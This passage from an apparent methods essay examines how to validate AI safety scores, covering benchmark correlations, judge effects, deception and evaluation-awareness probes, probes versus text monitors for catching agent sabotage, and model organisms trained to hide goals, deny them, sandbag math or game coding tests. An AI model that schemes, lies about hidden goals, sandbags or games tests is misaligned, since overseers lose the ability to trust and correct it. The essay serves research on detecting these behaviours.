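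These comparisons need many models. The standard test for two correlations that share a variable can show whether 0.35 (B_S with I_S) is significantly lower than 0.55 (B_S with B_D). With 30 models, the p-value is about 0.3, and the auditor would need a little over 100 models to get below 0.05. Even in the passing case, the difference between 0.65 and 0.30 needs about 40 models to reach the same threshold. If an auditor with 30 models finds no significant failure, that doesn't show that the score passed.

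### What 56 benchmarks measure

The closest thing to such a matrix for language models is the comparison of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues, which, as noted earlier, found weak agreement among safety benchmarks. It covers models from 31 families, 17 capability benchmarks on four concepts, and 39 safety benchmarks on seven. The researchers labeled each benchmark with a concept, based on what its developers said it measures. They then dropped four that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended on how a model formatted its answers, which left 48.

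Model rankings correlated consistently between capability benchmarks with the same label. Rankings varied widely between benchmarks for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe content), and many of the correlations were near or below zero.

Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual items, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(model i gets item j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

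Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the equation twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and checked how much better the separate abilities predicted them. A near-zero improvement in prediction suggests the two benchmarks measure the same thing.

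| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUROC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behavior and any capability | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single ability predicts answers on an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it predicts answers on two capability benchmarks. Predicting answers on two benchmarks with the same safety label is more likely to require separate abilities. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior also correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. As Desai and colleagues note, Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless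 requests) do look like distinct properties, since models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other.

Desai and colleagues also found large method effects. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response graded by a language model). Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between model-graded benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

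The exact sizes call for some caution because they depend heavily on how the researchers coded format. Concept and format also overlap, because the free-response refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge. But one multiple-choice refusal benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, and it clustered with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the other refusal tests. Similarly, racial bias and gender bias scores from one benchmark correlated more strongly with each other than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks did.

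BBQ, a bias benchmark, shows how a single test can have the wrong label. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. To test the label, Desai and colleagues computed

relabeling statistic = average |correlation| with reasoning benchmarks − average |correlation| with other bias benchmarks

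BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning more closely than bias, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, tracked knowledge more closely than bias, by 0.14. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, passed the test, fitting its own label much better than any capability label.

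Desai and colleagues caution that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, which could account for the weak agreement. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may explain many of the correlations. They suggest that future researchers estimate the main dimension along which models differ across all benchmarks and subtract what it predicts from each score.

The study covers only outputs. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes arranging nine existing metrics in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it also covers only outputs. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full matrix that crosses several safety properties with both behavioral and internal measures. Merging the two kinds of evidence under the reflective justification would require such a matrix.

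### Scorers and judges as methods

A behavioral benchmark combines a set of prompts with a scorer, so behavioral evidence isn't a single method. The scorer includes the model that judges the responses, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scorers. They took five harm benchmarks, all based on AI companies' usage policies, and graded the responses to each set of prompts with all five scorers. The responses came from 13 open models, including three whose makers had removed their refusals. Every scorer graded the same responses, so differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in what the models wrote.

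Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, since the pattern held for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05). One scorer flagged 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts, while the other four flagged 12% to 45% of the same responses.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied the third criterion, treating harm categories as properties and benchmarks as methods. The table gives the average rank correlations across models.

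| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
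| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass, and three of them pass by less than 0.01. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may use the same name for different things.

The failures for privacy, political campaigning and hate are substantial. In these categories, a model's rank depends heavily on which benchmark an auditor chooses. Many of the disputed responses discuss a sensitive topic without giving usable help, and scorers disagree about whether that counts as unsafe.

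The passes are weaker evidence than they look, because a correlation of 0.813 between fraud and other harms on the same benchmark suggests that a model that helps with fraud usually helps with other harms too. A general willingness to comply could produce nearly all the agreement in the top half of the table, and including models without refusals probably strengthens that agreement. An auditor could reasonably use these benchmarks to measure general compliance, but they offer little support for a separate fraud score.

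Human ratings can reveal method effects that language models share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 25 models answered a questionnaire about their own behavior and responded to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses to these requests on five traits, and 151 people rated a sample on the same traits. The human and model ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, but the questionnaire correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. People rated guardedness, or caution about requests, more reliably than the other traits, yet the models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −0.14.

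The exception is responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. For this trait, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the model judges but at only 0.18 with the human raters. Adjusting for response length and formatting didn't remove the agreement with the judges. Researchers who had checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have thought it fairly valid.

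One explanation is that language models share an idea of what a good assistant is like, and that this idea affects both how they describe themselves and how they grade others. The evidence for this is tentative. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042 without correction for multiple tests, and the data don't rule out a single cause behind all three measures.

A merged score could have the same problem. If an auditor trains a probe on responses labeled by a language model, and the same model grades the behavioral test, then the behavioral score B and the interpretability score I will both reflect that model's mistakes. The two scores may agree even where people would disagree with both.

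### Measures that detect something else

An auditor can sometimes find out what a measure detects by holding the suspected alternative constant. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) did this for measures of unfaithful reasoning in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, using about 1,300 pieces of written reasoning that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 unfaithful cases, 69% had a wrong answer.

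The researchers first tested how well they could detect unfaithful reasoning by knowing only whether the answer was wrong. This gave an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or exceeded every purpose-built metric. The best of those metrics removes steps from the reasoning and records how much the answer's probability changes, on the theory that the answer should depend more on faithful reasoning. Used as intended, it scored 0.349, well below chance, and it reached 0.651 only after the researchers reversed it. A language model prompted to act as a judge scored 0.782, better than correctness alone.

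Angdembay and colleagues then tested right and wrong answers separately, so that correctness could no longer help.

| Measure | AUROC, right answers only | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Best three metrics | 0.63 to 0.67 | Not detectably above chance |
| Language model as judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Most of the metrics' apparent success therefore came from detecting wrong answers. Even on right answers, one of the three metrics worked mainly because it counted unsupported steps, and longer reasoning has more of them. When the researchers divided that count by the total number of steps, the metric did no better than chance. The people who labeled the reasoning could probably see whether each answer was right, which may have exaggerated the link between wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning.

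Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on the same labels. A probe of Llama-3.1-8B detected unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.67, and a probe of Qwen-2.5-7B detected it behind right answers with an AUROC of about 0.70. Neither probe transferred reliably to the other kind of answer. Unfaithful errors and after-the-fact justifications of right answers may be different properties, even though both are called unfaithful reasoning, but the samples were too small to settle this.

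Probes can also learn the format of their training examples. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe could distinguish the two by layout alone.

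Devbunova independently varied whether a prompt was a test and whether it was in benchmark format, using benchmark questions, conversational test prompts, ordinary requests, and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often a probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| Probe training | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary request, benchmark format | Ordinary request, casual format |
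|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The usual probe's classifications tracked the format almost perfectly and didn't depend on the context. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two kinds of prompt in the training data. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe still classified nearly all ordinary requests as ordinary after they were rewritten in academic language.

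The second probe is clearly better, but its results don't prove that it detects context. It was trained on examples of all four kinds of prompt, so it may have learned to recognize the particular collections they came from. A stronger test would use new collections. The experiment also covers only one model. It shows that the usual probe is poor evidence that models recognize tests, but not that they can't.

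Matched pairs are another remedy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains its probe on 16 pairs of prompts that have the same task, style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. This removes the layout problem, but a probe trained this way could still respond to words such as "benchmark".

Deception probes face similar doubts, which bear directly on the worked matrix:

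- *Surface features.* *Position* (2026), a critique of research on human-like misalignment in AI, reports that existing deception probes often flagged honest text, such as sarcasm or the recital of a false statement.
- *Instructions.* According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions didn't consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers.
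- *Lying and deception.* *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that some "deception" probes had, in effect, learned from examples of lying. Someone can deceive without lying, for instance by leaving something out.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) comes closest to a discriminant test within interpretability evidence. The researchers built a probe and a set of examples for each of 16 types of deception, then ran every probe on every set. For 8 of the 16 types, the matching probe was among the best three, compared with 3 types expected by chance. This suggests the probes have some specificity, but for the other 8 types, at least three probes built for different types did better than the matching one.

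### Ruling out the rivals

An auditor of the merged sycophancy score has at least five rival explanations to test, each of which could make the behavioral evidence (B) and the interpretability evidence (I) agree even if the model has no tendency to defer.

| Rival | How it could make B and I agree | Test |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Weak models don't know the answers, so they adopt the expert's claim and draw on the expert's text | Add a capability score to the matrix, and use questions that the models answer correctly without the expert |
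| Topic | A model that is weak in medicine defers more on medical questions, and the sample has many of them | Compare models within each topic, then test on new topics |
| Length | A longer expert text is more persuasive and also collects more attribution | Fix the length of the text, or check whether length alone predicts both parts |
| Format | Some models favor the option that the prompt mentions last, whoever supports it | Vary the format independently of the expert's claim, and include prompts where a stranger or nobody supports the option |
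| Shared judge | The same language model grades B and labels the data behind I | Use different judges for the two parts, and have people rate a sample |

As a first check on capability, the auditor can compute a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly B and I would correlate among equally capable models:

r(B, I | C) = [r(B, I) − r(B, C) × r(I, C)] / √{[1 − r(B, C)²][1 − r(I, C)²]}

Suppose the behavioral score B and the interpretability score I correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at −0.70 with a capability score C. (These numbers are invented.) The partial correlation between B and I, controlling for C, is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22, so most of their agreement came from differences in capability.

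This adjustment can remove too little or too much. If C is a noisy measure of capability, some of the effect of capability remains. But more capable models may really be less deferential, for instance because their developers also trained them more carefully, and the adjustment would remove that difference.

Testing a model only on questions it answers correctly without the expert partly avoids this problem, because the model can't be giving in out of ignorance. But if the auditor selects questions separately for each model, weaker models will face easier ones. Using only questions that every model answers correctly gives them all the same test, but it leaves out the harder questions, on which an expert's opinion might matter most.

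## Testing whether internal evidence improves prediction

An auditor who claims only to forecast an outcome, such as how often a deployed model will endorse a user's mistaken belief about a medicine, can skip most of these tests. Insurers can predict accidents from a driver's age and annual mileage without assuming that the two reflect a single trait. But the merged score has to predict the outcome better than either the behavioral part (B) or the internal part (I) does alone, on models the auditor didn't use to build it.

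### Incremental validity

Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace incremental validity to Sechrest, who proposed it in 1963. Sechrest wanted a psychological test to improve on predictions from information that clinicians collect anyway, such as a case history and a brief interview, and on predictions from simpler, less expensive tests. Auditors of language models collect the text of the responses anyway, so I has to improve on predictions from B, not just on guessing. A richer record doesn't guarantee this improvement. In a 1984 review that Hunsley and Meyer describe, adding videotapes of interviews to the transcripts didn't make psychologists' assessments more valid.

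The improvement depends on three correlations. If Y is the outcome, the contribution of I beyond B is

s = [r(Y, I) − r(Y, B) × r(B, I)] / √[1 − r(B, I)²]

and s² is the extra share of the outcome's variance that I accounts for. In the table, which uses invented numbers, B correlates at 0.60 with the outcome and I at 0.40.

| Correlation between B and I | Correlation with the outcome, B alone | Correlation with the outcome, B and I together |
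|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last row, I adds almost nothing because B already contains nearly everything useful in it.

The internal measure I can improve prediction even when it doesn't correlate with the outcome. Suppose the behavioral score B rises partly because a model is ignorant, and ignorance is unrelated to the outcome. If I measures only ignorance, subtracting some of I from B removes irrelevant variance. For example, if B correlates at 0.6 with both I and the outcome, combining the two measures raises the correlation with the outcome to 0.75. The merging formula can't use I this way because it never gives either part a negative weight.

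An improvement also doesn't prove that I measures anything behavior can't. Suppose B and I are both noisy measures of one tendency, each with a reliability of 0.50, and the tendency correlates at 0.80 with the outcome. B alone then correlates at 0.57 with the outcome, and B and I together at 0.65. But doubling the number of behavioral prompts would also give 0.65, so for forecasting alone, the auditor can choose whichever costs less. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that standard regression methods often lead researchers to claim falsely that a measure adds something distinct, with error rates approaching 100% in some cases. The rates are highest in large samples, because more data make the improvement easier to detect without making B less noisy.

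### Running the test

The auditor can test for incremental validity in five steps:

1. Fix the outcome in advance and measure it separately from B and I.
2. Fit a prediction from behavior alone, using the best behavioral measure available. In the Fujitsu audit, a probe's large advantage over a weak comparator almost vanished against a better one.
3. Add I and fit the prediction again on the same models.
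4. Apply both predictions, and one from I alone, to new models. Versions of one base model should all go into either the fitting data or the new data.
5. Compare the AUROC and calibration of the predictions, and report an interval for the difference.

Predicted risks are well calibrated if they match observed rates, so about 20% of the models with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the problem. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the auditor groups similar predictions, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on ranking. A score can rank models perfectly and still be twice the true risk for every model, which would mislead anyone using it to set a release threshold.

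To compute the interval, the auditor randomly resamples the models with replacement about a thousand times, recomputing both AUROCs and recording their difference each time. The interval spans the middle 95% of these differences. Detecting a small improvement requires many models. If B correlates at 0.60 with the outcome and adding I raises the correlation to 0.63, a standard test needs about 120 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

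It is easy to bias this test by using outcome labels that aren't independent of the evidence. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of teachers who rate pupils' intelligence after seeing their test scores, which makes the test look more valid than it is. If one language model both grades the responses for the behavioral evidence (B) and labels the outcome, B has an unfair advantage, as in an early version of the Fujitsu audit. If the model that labels the outcome also labeled a probe's training data, the internal evidence (I) has the advantage instead.

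There is no accepted rule for how large an improvement has to be. Hunsley and Meyer cite research on hiring in which tests of mental ability correlated at 0.51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the applicant's work raised the correlation to 0.63. Just as an employer can compare that gain with the cost of the extra test, an auditor can compare the gain from internal evidence with the cost of getting access to a model's activations.

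### Ensembles that detect hallucinations

Researchers have tested merged predictions most thoroughly in hallucination detection, where they can check the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) combined several confidence scores into a weighted average and tuned the weights on graded responses. The average usually predicted better than the individual scores, but the test covered only short answers, and the tuning and test questions came from the same datasets.

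*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) covers harder conditions, with four models from Google and OpenAI and nine datasets of short answers, long answers and code. Some of the scorers compare a response with ten others the model gave to the same prompt. Others use the model's token probabilities or ask a model whether the response is correct. The researchers trained a supervised ensemble, a classifier that learns from labeled examples how to combine the scores, and tried four ways of combining them. They repeated the analysis on 25 random splits of the data into 70% for training and 30% for testing.

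The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. It was also better calibrated than every single scorer in 29 of the 32, and its calibration error never exceeded 0.06. The AUROC gains were modest, at 0.01 to 0.02 on code and about 0.07 at most. Simple methods such as logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 labeled responses to get most of the benefit. Since finding the best single scorer also takes labeled responses, building the ensemble requires little extra work.

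Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single scorer using the test data, which favors the single scorers, but they also gave the ensembles an advantage by counting whichever of the four did best in each setting.

The researchers then trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another of the same type, such as a second set of math problems. The ensembles beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 cases, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Their AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of ensembles trained on the second dataset itself. The researchers didn't test transfer from math to factual questions, or from one model to another. A safety auditor would need transfer between models, because a merged score has to work on models that didn't exist when the auditor set the score's weights.

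Chauhan and colleagues conclude that ensembles limited to the text of the responses are nearly as effective as full ones. In the 20 settings with short answers, these output-only ensembles beat the best output-only scorer 19 times, but they beat the best scorer of any kind only 10 times. On average, the full ensembles scored about 0.03 higher than the output-only ones, and their gain over the best single scorer was about the same size. The extra signals therefore seem to help somewhat, but they can also hurt. For one model and dataset, the full ensemble scored 0.822 and the output-only one 0.857.

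The study supports combining signals when labeled outcomes are available, but it doesn't show that interpretability evidence helps. Its "white-box" signals are token probabilities, which describe the model's final output rather than its activations. The researchers couldn't access activations because the four models are closed, and they leave open whether detectors based on activations would do as well. The study also doesn't test the combined signals in a merged safety score.

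### Probes against text monitors

Most studies that use activations compare probes with text monitors instead of combining them. A text monitor is a language model that reads another model's inputs and outputs and flags problems. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized text monitors with far less compute, but left open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's internals. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says that probes alone are less accurate than classifiers based on language models, so developers often run a probe before a classifier. This uses both kinds of evidence without merging them, since the probe only selects which cases go to the classifier, which needs more compute.

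The best results for probes come from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts to recognize when a model says something it believes to be false. Usually, something in the transcript shows what the model should believe, such as a tool result that contradicts its statement. They then gave AI agents ordinary tasks in simulated computer environments and also told some of them to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. They filled in "Yes" and "No" as replies and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two.

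In the SHADE-Arena environment, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. In the BashArena environment, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference can be larger in practice. With each detector set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

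The monitors, though, had access to the agent's actions but not to its written reasoning or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), whereas activations can carry information from everything the agent has read. A monitor with access to the reasoning might have done as well as the activation-based methods. The monitors based on leading commercial models also did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

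The study also doesn't show how well a combined score would perform. Combining the probe and the monitor could help a lot if they miss different steps, but would hardly help if they miss the same ones. Researchers can test this by giving a text monitor the probe's scores and measuring how much it improves. Parrack and colleagues (2025) used this design, called the black-to-white comparison, to evaluate deception probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite that work among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but the value of a merged score depends on how much the probe improves the monitor, not on which performs better alone.

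The value of internal evidence can also vary between models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering science questions. A user suggested a wrong answer, and Duszenko looked for the sentences that committed a model to accepting or rejecting it. The model finished its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after, and Duszenko compared how often it reached the correct answer. The table shows how accurately a probe and a text classifier identified these sentences. The probe used the activations at the end of the sentence, and the text classifier used only its words. Guessing would score 50%.

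| Model | Probe | Text classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

Duszenko interprets the Llama result as evidence of an internal state that isn't visible in the text. That conclusion is too strong, because the text classifier only counts words, and a language model that understood the sentences might have done much better. For Falcon, Duszenko suggests that the information lies in parts of the model's unusual architecture that the probe didn't reach. The evidence for this is unclear, because the paper reports 79.3% accuracy at layer 34 in one comparison but says elsewhere that accuracy at that layer is at chance.

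Even so, the table shows a risk for the running example. An auditor who had tested only the Llama model would have given the internal part of the score a large weight, which might have worsened predictions for Falcon.

### Internal tools in the hands of an investigator

Hunsley and Meyer distinguish between adding a test result to a statistical formula and giving it to a clinician who makes a judgment. The studies so far took the first approach. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the second, using an AI agent as the investigator.

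They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favoring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. In each condition, the agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

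With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used only model outputs. The best raised success to 58.0%. It has a second model write many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Internal tools did worse, and one that pushes activations toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The table shows the average effect of adding one of five internal tools.

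| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behavior | Imitating answers that don't confess | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers that don't confess | Within about 1 point of zero |
| Documents describing the behavior | A method that also penalizes confessions | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | A method that also penalizes confessions | −3.8 |

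A useful tool can lower the success rate because the agent has limited time and may follow false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. An internal tool found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the behavior. A statistical formula might have used those features. AuditBench is therefore weak evidence about merged scores, but good evidence about what happens when an investigator receives many internal readings.

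It also shows how much behavioral testing can improve. When the agent had transcripts from Petri, an automated system that tests models in long conversations, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. An auditor who finds that internal evidence improves on basic behavioral testing should check whether better behavioral testing would remove the gain.

### When the text already settles the answer

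Much of the difference between these results depends on whether the text contains the answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof. Let Y be the question, T the transcript and A the activations. H(Y | T) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after someone has read T. The information that activations add is

H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, A)

If the transcript determines the answer, the first term is zero. The second term lies between zero and the first, so it is also zero, and the activations add nothing. Denamganaï states this result for written explanations of activations, but the same argument applies to the activations themselves.

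The proof applies to a reader who extracts everything from the text. Real monitors miss things, so a probe can still help when the transcript contains the answer. This may explain Duszenko's result for Llama, where the competing classifier was weak. It may also explain why probes have a small advantage at detecting sabotage, where the agent's actions are mostly visible and a capable monitor catches most of the sabotage.

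Activations can add information beyond the text, even for an ideal reader, if the answer depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone with the weights could compute the activations from the text, but a text monitor doesn't have the weights, and the activations can contain information about what the model learned.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with eight models that had each learned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. When two of these models deny the same goal, one can be lying and the other honest, and a monitor that reads only the text can't tell which one is lying. Probes distinguished lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model that had learned to do badly at math on purpose. The researchers kept only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed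 as lies, and honest denials where the reasoning showed no sign of lying, so these were probably the clearer cases.

This is the best evidence that internals can reveal something the text doesn't. But a simpler measure did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe. An auditor may therefore need only token probabilities rather than activations, and some companies already provide token probabilities to customers.

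In the sycophancy example, the transcript settles whether a model adopted the expert's wrong claim on the test, so internal evidence (I) can't improve on behavioral evidence (B) there. Internal evidence might still help predict what the model will do with next year's users.

### Models trained to have known flaws

To test whether a score predicts hidden goals, an auditor needs models whose hidden goals are known. Developers rarely discover a hidden goal in an ordinary model, and failing to find one doesn't show that the model has none. Researchers therefore train models to have a particular flaw and call them model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans. However, a planted flaw may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises on its own.

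Narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so internal tools may look better on model organisms than they would on ordinary models, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Output-based tools can also gain an advantage from how a model organism was trained. The best one in AuditBench prompts models to continue plain text, and it did best on models that had learned their behavior from plain documents, with success rates above 80%.

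Training that erodes a model's general knowledge may also distort results in the other direction, by making an internal tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reexamined 19 small models that other researchers had trained by various methods to have harmless quirks. The logit lens, which translates a model's activations into likely words, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

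The pattern wasn't consistent in a second experiment. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to have biases about patients' race, gender or age. A tool that examines models' internals detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage from training caused the differences. But they suggest that an auditor can't correct for artificial training by discounting every result by a fixed amount.

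The main reply is that such models are the only source of known answers about hidden goals. The evidence they provide is imperfect, but without them an auditor couldn't calculate an AUROC at all. This reply is persuasive for hidden goals but not for every outcome. An auditor can observe how often deployed models endorse false beliefs about medicines, and should use those records instead. Some test cases also occur without anyone planting the behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive topics, and every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, a monitor that knows the facts can recognize these falsehoods from the text, which is how the researchers labeled them, so the case doesn't show that internal evidence is necessary.

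Auditors who rely on model organisms can make the test more demanding by training organisms with several methods, fitting the score on the organisms from some methods, and testing it on those from a held-out method. They can also check, as Wang and colleagues did, that each organism still resembles the model it came from in its knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations. If I improves predictions for only one method, as the internal tools did in AuditBench, auditors have little reason to expect an improvement on ordinary models.

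Calibration needs separate treatment because flaws are much more common among model organisms than among ordinary models. Suppose a score flags 90% of models with a hidden goal and 10% of those without one. If half of the test models have a hidden goal, 90% of the flagged models do. If only 1 in 100 ordinary models has one, about 8% of the flagged models do, even if the score flags both groups at the same rates as in the test. Without an estimate of how common hidden goals are, an auditor can report how well the score ranks models, but not the probability that a flagged model has a hidden goal.

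## Checking that scores are comparable across models

A merged score can predict well and still rank models wrongly if the same number stands for different amounts of deference in different models. Psychologists say a score has measurement invariance when it stands for the same amount of a property in every group they compare. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a survey comparing attitudes toward immigration in Germany and the United States. If a question sounds harsher in one language, people with the same attitude will answer it differently. Few comparative studies in the social sciences check for measurement invariance.

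### Levels of invariance

The reflective equation from earlier needs one more term, an intercept ν:

I = ν + λS + e

Here ν is the average score of a model whose tendency to defer, S, is zero. Both ν and the loading λ may differ between groups, such as model families.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which measures reflect the property | Nothing yet |
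| Metric | Also the loadings | How the property varies with something else, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the property |

In an invented example, two model families both have a loading of 0.40, but their intercepts are 0.20 and 0.40. When S is 0.5, a model from the first family scores 0.40 and a model from the second scores 0.60, so a ranking would wrongly place the second model higher. Because the loadings are equal, a 0.04 rise in score still means the same increase in deference in both families. If the second family's loading were 0.20, the same rise would mean twice as large an increase there. Ranking models from different families therefore requires scalar invariance.

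Survey researchers test for invariance by first fitting the equation in every country. They then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts, checking each time whether the fit gets clearly worse. This works because each country has many respondents. A single language model provides only one data point, so an auditor could treat a model family as the group and train versions of its models that defer to different degrees. The auditor would also need several measures of deference, because with only one, they couldn't tell a high intercept from a high level of deference.

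### Why internal scores are harder to compare

Behavioral scores have a milder form of the problem, which arises when the auditor treats answers as evidence of an underlying trait. If two models answer the same prompts and the auditor scores the answers by the same rule, adopting the wrong claim 80% of the time means the same thing for both as a description of behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites earlier work in which language models refused about 30% of the items on standard human questionnaires, and in which scores shifted by 5% to 20% when researchers translated an item.

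Internal scores have no common basis across models, because models differ in their number of layers, the length of their activation vectors and the way they split text into tokens. The tenth number in one model's activations has no counterpart in another's. Researchers therefore usually train a new probe for each model, and each probe has its own scale.

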